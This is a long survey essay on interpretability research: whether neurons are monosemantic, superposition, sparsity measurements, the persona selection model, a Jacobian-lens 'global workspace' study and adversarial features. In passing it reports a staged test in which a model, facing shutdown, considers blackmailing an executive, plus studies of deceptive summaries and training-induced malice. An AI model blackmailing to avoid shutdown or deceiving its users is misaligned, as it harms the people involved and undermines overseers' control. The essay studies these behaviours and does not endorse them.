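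*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, an image classifier older than InceptionV1, the network studied in *Zoom In* and its successors. AlexNet's neurons were harder to interpret than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and they explained the network less completely. This counts against neurons as a general unit of explanation, but Cammarata could fairly reply that AlexNet predates the improvements he credits.

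Cammarata also trained the improved network at sizes spanning a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron stood for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition should appear when a network is short of neurons, but he saw neurons for broader concepts instead of unrelated mixtures.

Gao describes a harsher version of the test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. All 10 neurons were readable. One "curves and rings" neuron did work that had been divided among ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected circles.

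This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy model, sharing helps only when features are rare, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. According to the theory, a network should merge or drop such common features when it runs out of room. The results from the last layer are more relevant, since specific kinds of car and dog are rare. Even so, an image classifier of this type sorts pictures into about a thousand categories, while a language model has to handle anything people write about.

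### What the neurons of a language model do

The neurons in most current language models have an extra part that the simple description of a neuron leaves out. Each one takes two readings of the residual stream $x$, along a "gate" direction $g$ and an "up" direction $u$, and multiplies them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

When the gate reading is strongly negative, SiLU is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream. When the gate is open, the second reading can make the activation $a$ positive or negative, so the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of its output vector $w$. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles because they can mean different things. The "John" neuron acts at the negative pole, where it adds a positive multiple of $-w$.

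In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he and his colleagues now estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and they don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

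Those percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and says he included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one. For example, his Titanic neuron also activates weakly on other sea voyages and the steam engines of the period, which different readers might count as one topic or three. The same neuron seemed to have an unrelated job until the team noticed that it often predicted "boat" as the next word. The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding words.

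A neuron can look mixed because the tool is poor, as Cammarata says, but someone determined to find a single function can also stretch the description until it fits. The 90% figure would be stronger evidence if the people who did the sorting hadn't known which theory was at stake.

### Testing descriptions against behaviour

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tried to avoid this problem by checking what neurons do and how well a description predicts it. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

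They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the strongest few percent of its positive or negative activations.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output. They grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The words' similar endings might explain the pairing, as might the fact that Colorado has tornadoes, but it is hard to know whether either explanation is right. They accept that some neurons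 really are polysemantic.

Finally, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they gave to another model. That model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and used these estimates in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired, at least where the neuron fires strongly. They could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

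The last of these results is hard to explain away, because a description that only summarised past examples would be a poor guide to new text that activates the neuron more strongly than any of them. The 95% is less impressive, because random text makes an easy comparison. Text about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from text about Utah. A judge with 95% accuracy could also be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a hundred, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would fire on only about one in six of the flagged passages.

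### Judging neurons by what they write

The "John" neuron seems to be a mixture if one lists what activates it, since password cracking and the New Testament have little in common. Shone and Dunlap instead examined what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron that fires in many unrelated contexts may still add the same thing in all of them.

To read the vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which estimates how a change in the middle of a model affects its later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages this effect over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise. With the lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

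This is probably the best answer to the old lists of unrelated inputs, but it partly changes the question from whether networks have one part for each everyday concept to whether someone can say what a neuron does. The "John" neuron counts as a success because it promotes one word. It is still a poor match for an everyday concept, because a person would say that John the Ripper and the Gospel writer are two different things that happen to share a name.

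Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, though removing it requires finding most of them.

### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit.

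Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many for each token. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which compute every neuron for every token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
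|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the rise may come from how the test works, because a larger model usually starts with a lower loss, which makes an allowance of 2.9% of that loss smaller. The study shows that reading those neurons one at a time won't explain an answer, because nobody can hold 286,000 descriptions in mind for a single token. It doesn't show that any of the neurons is unreadable. Cammarata expects AI agents to do most of the work of interpreting them.

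The study also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure would be higher if it counted the one expert that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers the share it needs to 12%.

Routing may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, neurons in that expert will look selective because their inputs vary so little. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the real router. It has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

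### How much a readable neuron explains

Several well-known researchers thought that enthusiasm for the essay had gone too far. A news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), summarises MIT Technology Review's account of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and objected that the essay would make the public too optimistic about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

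Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, just as a person can know what nearly every word in a contract means and still not know what it commits them to. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Some evidence suggests that combinations of neurons matter quite a lot. In Shone and Dunlap's second paper, individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The model evidently holds information about harmful text that a few well-chosen neurons don't capture. But inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to what the model does. So researchers can also follow combinations of neurons, at least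 on some tasks.

Weak activations are harder to deal with, and the problem has come up before. Anthropic once designed a type of neuron, called SoLU, to be easier to read, and many of the neurons did seem to be. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* suggests that the network may have had two tiers of features. Those that lined up with neurons dominated the activations, while the others stayed weak and had a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature was present. A later step in the network then amplified the weak ones.

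The 2.9% result limits how much a hidden tier of this kind could be doing in Qwen, since removing nearly all the weak activations barely hurt the model on average. But if weak activations matter only for one token in a thousand, removing them would hardly change the average loss, and those rare cases may be the ones an auditor cares about.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar worry about the choice of test material. It points out that people wanted interpretability to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so explanations that work on ordinary documents prove little. The post suggests testing explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the odd tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that a researcher should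 learn more from an explanation of a model's behaviour than from the prompt.

### Compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Linda Linsefors takes a position between the two camps. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026), she argues that a well-trained transformer with little spare capacity uses superposition, or something like it, in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

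The residual stream needs compression much more than a single MLP layer does. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and they all write to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons for every dimension, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. A single MLP layer has only three and a half times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that a network would probably lose more to correcting the errors than it gained.

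Her other piece of evidence comes from parameter decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{T}.$$

Each part measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and outputs a proportional amount of $u_c$. There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. The method looks for one where, on any given input, switching off all but a few parts leaves the network's output almost unchanged. A part is alive if the network needs it for at least some inputs.

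If an MLP layer packed more computations into its neurons than it had neurons, a good decomposition should find more live parts than neurons. Linsefors reports that VPD, a method from Goodfire, finds fewer. This is a better kind of evidence than readable labels, because it doesn't rely on anyone's idea of what counts as one concept. But a method that mistakenly counted separate computations as one would also give a low number.

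An obvious objection is that language models know more facts than they have neurons. Linsefors doesn't think they need superposition for that, and a result about storage shows why the numbers needn't be a problem. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, show how to build an MLP that stores $F$ facts with a number of weights proportional to $F \log F$, which is the best possible rate. A layer with $m$ neurons and a stream of $d$ dimensions has at least $2dm$ weights. Ignoring constant factors, it can therefore hold about

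$$\frac{F}{m} \approx \frac{2d}{\log F}$$

facts per neuron. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a million facts, that comes to about 400, taking the logarithm to base 2. The limit on facts comes from the number of weights, and each neuron has thousands of them. This doesn't settle how real models divide up the work, but it does mean that counting facts can't show that a layer has more features than neurons.

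Even if Linsefors is right that neurons are readable, that won't make a model easy to read. The direct connection between an earlier neuron and a later one depends on the overlap between what the first writes and what the second reads. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, so nearly every pair of neurons has some connection, whether or not it does anything useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour interference weights. They accept the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but even perfectly understood neurons would have misleading connections if they communicated through a crowded residual stream.

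Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, seems to expect something similar. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts that MLP layers will be fairly tractable as they are, and that the residual stream and attention will each need a different tool.

### Measurements that could decide between the two views

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is a claim about how many features a network represents. The best test would therefore be to count them, and parameter decomposition is the closest thing to a direct count. If better versions found many more live parts than neurons in the MLP layers of a large language model, that would count heavily against the views of both Cammarata and Linsefors. If the count stayed low, and the method was known to detect extra computations that researchers had planted, superposition in neurons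 would become hard to defend.

Researchers could also look for a real case like the car feature spread across neurons that mainly detect dogs. They would need to find a concept that a group of neurons carries jointly but no single neuron carries, and show that editing only that combination changes how a later part of the network behaves. One clear example would show that superposition happens in practice, and a few dozen found by a systematic search would give some idea of how common it is.

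The pairings inside mixed neurons offer another test. Researchers could take every neuron with two modes, shuffle the modes to make random pairs, and ask people who don't know which pairs are real to rate how closely the two modes in each pair are related. Recursive generalisation predicts that the real pairs will score much higher, and that saved copies of the model from earlier in training will show one mode developing from the other. Superposition predicts that the real and random pairs will score about the same, but that the concepts in the real pairs will seldom occur in the same text.

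Readability scores for neurons need to be compared with scores from untrained networks, just as those for autoencoders did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible results on untrained networks. It compares the problem to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The same agents should therefore describe neurons, autoencoder entries and random directions, in both trained and untrained models, without knowing which is which.

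*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) offers a measure that doesn't rely on descriptions. It compares a neuron's weights with every token in the model's vocabulary. For a neuron with one coherent concept, a few tokens score far above the rest, a pattern called high kurtosis. The method rotates a neuron's weights to find the directions where this pattern is strongest, which splits a mixed neuron into cleaner parts. If the rotation rarely improved on the original neurons in large models, that would support Cammarata's view without anyone having to decide what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate directly with a labelling study.

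## The view that psychological terms fit at a coarser level

Some people think that ordinary psychological terms describe what a whole network does, so the terms can apply even if parts such as neurons do not fit everyday ideas about minds. The best-known version of this view is Dennett's intentional stance, according to which a system has beliefs and goals if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well.

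Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, in the words of a rival's designer, thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful because an opponent could plan on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program stated that rule. The habit came from many parts of the program working together.

A psychological description has to predict more than a simpler one would. Someone could say that a stone wants to reach the ground, but gravity already predicts its fall. Smolin and Wilder's inferred degree of belief does fairly well by this standard, since a single number accounts for many answers. The weakness of the approach is that it relies on observed behaviour. Two models could give the same answers in every test and act differently afterwards because their mechanisms differ.

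In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed keeping the everyday terms but also looking inside the system, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is closed", and believing it and wanting it to be true are two different attitudes to it. Researchers can't tell from an active "Golden Gate Bridge" feature whether the model believes the bridge is closed, wants it closed or is writing a story in which it is. Chalmers would like them to be able to log a system's attitudes as they change.

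### The character and the network that writes it

Any such log would need to specify whose attitudes it records, because a language model can write the words of many characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the beliefs and goals people notice in an AI assistant belong mainly to one of these characters.

This account begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. To continue a story well about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training, in which developers reinforce some replies and discourage others, then selects and refines a persona called the Assistant. On this account, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant believes, as it does for a character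 in a novel, but it may not make sense to ask what the network believes.

The account predicts that training on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also gave other answers that fit the nineteenth century, such as that the United States has 38 states. Training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The code is much the same in both cases, so the different results probably come from what it implies about the person writing it.

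Some odd behaviour also makes more sense if the Assistant is built from human and fictional characters. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, ending with the words "my secret goal of", the model added "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training had rewarded any such goal, so an auditor who took the confession literally would probably mistake a detail from stories about AI for a real goal of Claude's.

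People can easily think of a character that fits a result after seeing it, so predictions made before training would be better evidence. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. The network might be a simulator with no aims of its own, or it might have its own aims and play the Assistant when doing so serves them. In the second case, even a perfect description of the Assistant's goals could fail to predict what the system will do.

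### How the Jacobian lens works

People distinguish between thoughts they can report and processes that run automatically. Dennett's account doesn't require a network to contain anything like this division, but in July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the company's Claude models contain something like it. They found it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used to read neurons.

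To build the lens, they imagined changing the residual stream slightly at one token in the middle of the model, and calculated how this would change the stream in the last layer, both for that token and for later ones. The result is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. They averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand pieces of text, which gave one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

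Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's own output matrix, $W_U$, then turns that estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Averaging across texts separates what an activation is about from what it does on one prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a "spider" activation makes the answer "8" more likely. In most other texts it has no such effect, but it often makes the word "spider" more likely at some later point. The average therefore keeps the link to "spider" and loses most of the link to "8".

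An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly. It works well near the end of a model but less well earlier, where the layers represent things differently. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) compares the two on a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

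Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction $v_i$ at each layer. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so some mixture of them could reproduce almost any activation, which would be uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts:

$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le 25.$$

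The set of all such mixtures is called the J-space. The same neurons also carry everything else, so the J-space isn't a separate place in the network. The number of directions was set at 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more typically improved the reconstruction no more than adding random ones.

The researchers could also edit an activation. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured the amounts $c$ of those two directions, exchanged them, and left the rest alone. With the two directions as the columns of $V$, and $V^{+}$ as its pseudoinverse,

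$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c).$$

After this edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs instead of 8.

### Five tests of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues took their predictions from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised, largely independent systems. On this theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the systems can read. The researchers tested for five properties that such a workspace should have.

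| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Swap the sport that the model has silently chosen | It names rugby instead of soccer |
| Control on request | Ask the model to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" tops the lens's list, and the copied sentence doesn't mention fruit |
| Internal reasoning | Swap the unstated middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changes to match in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
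| Flexible use | Make the same swap, such as China for France, under different questions | The answer fits the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | Swap French for Spanish after a Spanish passage | The model calls the language French but continues the passage in Spanish |

Report is the least surprising of these, because the lens selects directions for their effect on later words. A better test used concept directions found without the lens. The researchers derived them from activations recorded just before the model answered requests to talk about various concepts, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. But when the researchers made swaps of equal size with each part, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers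 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

They ran a similar test on the unstated steps in 90 two-step questions. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space amounts fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

The evidence for flexible use is weaker because the ordinary swap worked only 40% of the time. It worked best on countries and poorly on number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens's directions for number words may poorly match those the model uses.

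### What the rest of the activity does

The J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean it holds a tenth of the information. The J-space is also a little larger than that figure suggests, because variance depends on the square of a vector's length. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole.

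Much of the rest appears to deal with grammar and bookkeeping. For example, a model that continues a text with fixed line lengths has to track how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the J-lens while the model did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When they asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

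The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even with the widest band, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from passages about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, and it became worse than Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because writing them down partly replaced the J-space.

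Everyday psychology would recognise the division between deliberate and automatic processing. But the Spanish experiment also creates a problem for the intentional stance. After the swap, the model describes the passage as French but goes on writing Spanish, so it is hard to say which language it believes it is reading. Defenders of the stance can reply that the two mechanisms agree in an unedited model, so ascribing one belief normally predicts both kinds of behaviour. People's reports can also conflict with their behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues mention blindsight, in which patients with a damaged visual field can guess an object's location better than chance while reporting that they don't see it.

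### Using the contents to explain behaviour

People often explain an action by saying what someone believed. Gurnee and colleagues tested such an explanation in a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model may have refrained from blackmail partly because it took the situation for a test. When the researchers removed the directions for about thirty words like "fake" and "fictional", attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most of the remaining runs, the model refused on ethical grounds.

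Anthropic invited outside experts to review the research and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, thinks this result is hard to interpret because removing the directions may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "test" in its reasoning, and what it writes there affects what it does next. He still expects that recognising the test made some difference, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

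The researchers also tried to change a model's behaviour by changing only what it would say about that behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give a short ethical reflection when someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 with the training, but rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection. In a test with deceptive role-play instructions, removing word directions like these undid only part of the improvement. Nanda liked the method but thought other theories could have suggested it.

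### Whether models notice concepts placed in their activations

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added directions for particular concepts to models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. A model succeeded only if it reported the thought before writing anything that revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. That rate is too low to rely on, but production models almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey hadn't added one.

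Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of this test with J-lens directions for 100 concepts, and the model named the right one in most trials. This variant measures whether a model can name a concept once the reply assumes there is one. That seems easier than Lindsey's test, and the success rate isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20%. When the researchers injected nothing but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model was most likely to say "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. So the model was wrong about the injection, but its answer matched something in its activations.

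Naming the concept depended on a few attention heads that carry J-space contents from one token to another. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that do this most strongly cut the success rate from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

The J-lens may also show a model reacting to its own failures. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model (the model before post-training). The researchers call this tentative evidence of self-monitoring, because the word could be a reaction to the instruction rather than the failure.

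Differences between the base and post-trained models also bear on the persona selection model. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "dangerous" in the post-trained model before the user's message had ended. At the same point in the base model, it showed words such as "pain". Post-training seems to fill the J-space with the Assistant's reactions, much as Marks and colleagues would expect. But when the post-trained model played other characters, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the start of its turn. The Assistant may be more than one character among many, since something like its point of view persists while the model plays someone else.

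### What the workspace lacks

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory, regard the J-space as a landmark in consciousness research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they also describe several important differences between Claude and the brain. The brain keeps a thought active by sending signals in loops, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Claude has no body that could give it pleasure or pain. It also has no lasting memory of events, because a conversation doesn't change its connections.

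Gurnee and colleagues respond to the point about loops by arguing that a stack of layers can do what a loop does for a limited number of steps, and that a model can continue for longer by writing text and reading it back. They accept that the workspace lacks parts of the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) expresses doubt that any experiment could settle that question.

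Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. The Anthropic team then gave the model inputs that blended the names of two countries. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply to matching one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, since people can usually hold three or four. In another test, with lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present at once, and only one or two in any single layer.

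Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing self-control as well. The Anthropic team gave the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. If the direction only prompted the model to say "France", removing it would not have this effect.

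In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long question whether the J-space is a single workspace. They find strong evidence that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. But these representations might enter and influence the rest of the network by separate routes, with no common mechanism. Their wide influence is weak evidence of a shared workspace, because the lens was likely to find influential directions anyway. The attention heads that relay J-space contents suggest a shared mechanism, but Butlin and colleagues would like to see heads that relay more of those contents more accurately. If the J-space is only a loose collection of representations, reading it may not reveal a single train of thought.

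Nanda's team also tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They had some success with the tests of report and control on request, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the middle step. In Claude, swaps of the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is the main reason to think Claude uses the middle step to find the answer. The Qwen results don't support the same conclusion, though Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

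### What a lens made of words can find

The J-lens can label only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. A concept with no short name may be spread over many words or not appear at all. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists of tokens, and they don't know whether these are noise or contents they fail to recognise.

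Even a perfect list of words would not be the log that Chalmers wants, because "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how the three are connected or whether the model believes the connection. "Bridge" appears both when a model tries to think about a bridge and when it tries not to. The lens is also better at showing the results of a calculation than how the model reached them. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, as one might expect from a person doing the sum, but it didn't show how the model did each step.

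Nanda's team found an example of how much the vocabulary matters. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The lens showed such phrases when the model read puns, crossword clues and lines that might be poetry. When the team suppressed them, the model missed the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and replied with nutrition advice. They chose this example by hand and call the work preliminary, but suppressing these tokens also did more harm than the comparison in a broader test. They suspect that English-language models represent something similar that a single-token lens can't show.

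Gurnee and colleagues agree that the lens captures the workspace only approximately, and have methods for extending it to phrases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the lens by sorting activations into clusters, calculating a Jacobian for each, and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor results. Their J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably, but still describes them in single tokens.

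Gurnee and colleagues think words may have a special role because a language model can only produce tokens. If so, models that can also generate images might develop a partly visual workspace. But some of their measurements suggest that words fit the workspace imperfectly even in a language model. In the early part of the workspace, the next MLP layer amplified certain sparse autoencoder features even more strongly than it did the J-lens directions. These features lay close to the J-space but didn't have to correspond to single tokens, and they may be nearer to the representations the model actually uses.

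## The view that networks use concepts people have no words for

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a neuron, later known as the sentiment neuron, that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, would prefer a new name for its concept, to mark it as the machine's version of sentiment. The familiar word encourages people to assume that the neuron responds to whatever they would call sentiment, so they may not look for cases where its concept differs from their own.

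On this view, networks have some concepts that people lack, and even the concepts that seem to match human ones would turn out to differ on close inspection. To support this, someone has to find a network using a useful concept that people have no word for and that isn't a quirk of that one network.

### Patterns in photographs that people can't see

Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels of a dog photograph can make an image classifier label it a cat, although people notice no difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the altered pixels in these adversarial examples contain real evidence of a cat, of a kind that people can't see. Many researchers had treated such examples as glitches.

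They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after an opponent has made the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

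A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using these features as much as for using ears or tails.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn from non-robust features alone. For each training photograph, they picked a new class, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier chose that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

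| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new class for every picture of a given class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is probably the most persuasive, although it has the lowest scores. If every dog picture has the label "cat", a classifier that relies on visible features will learn to call dogs cats and fail on normal photographs. In the random version, a little visible information about the new class can leak into the pictures, though Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for only a small amount of the accuracy.

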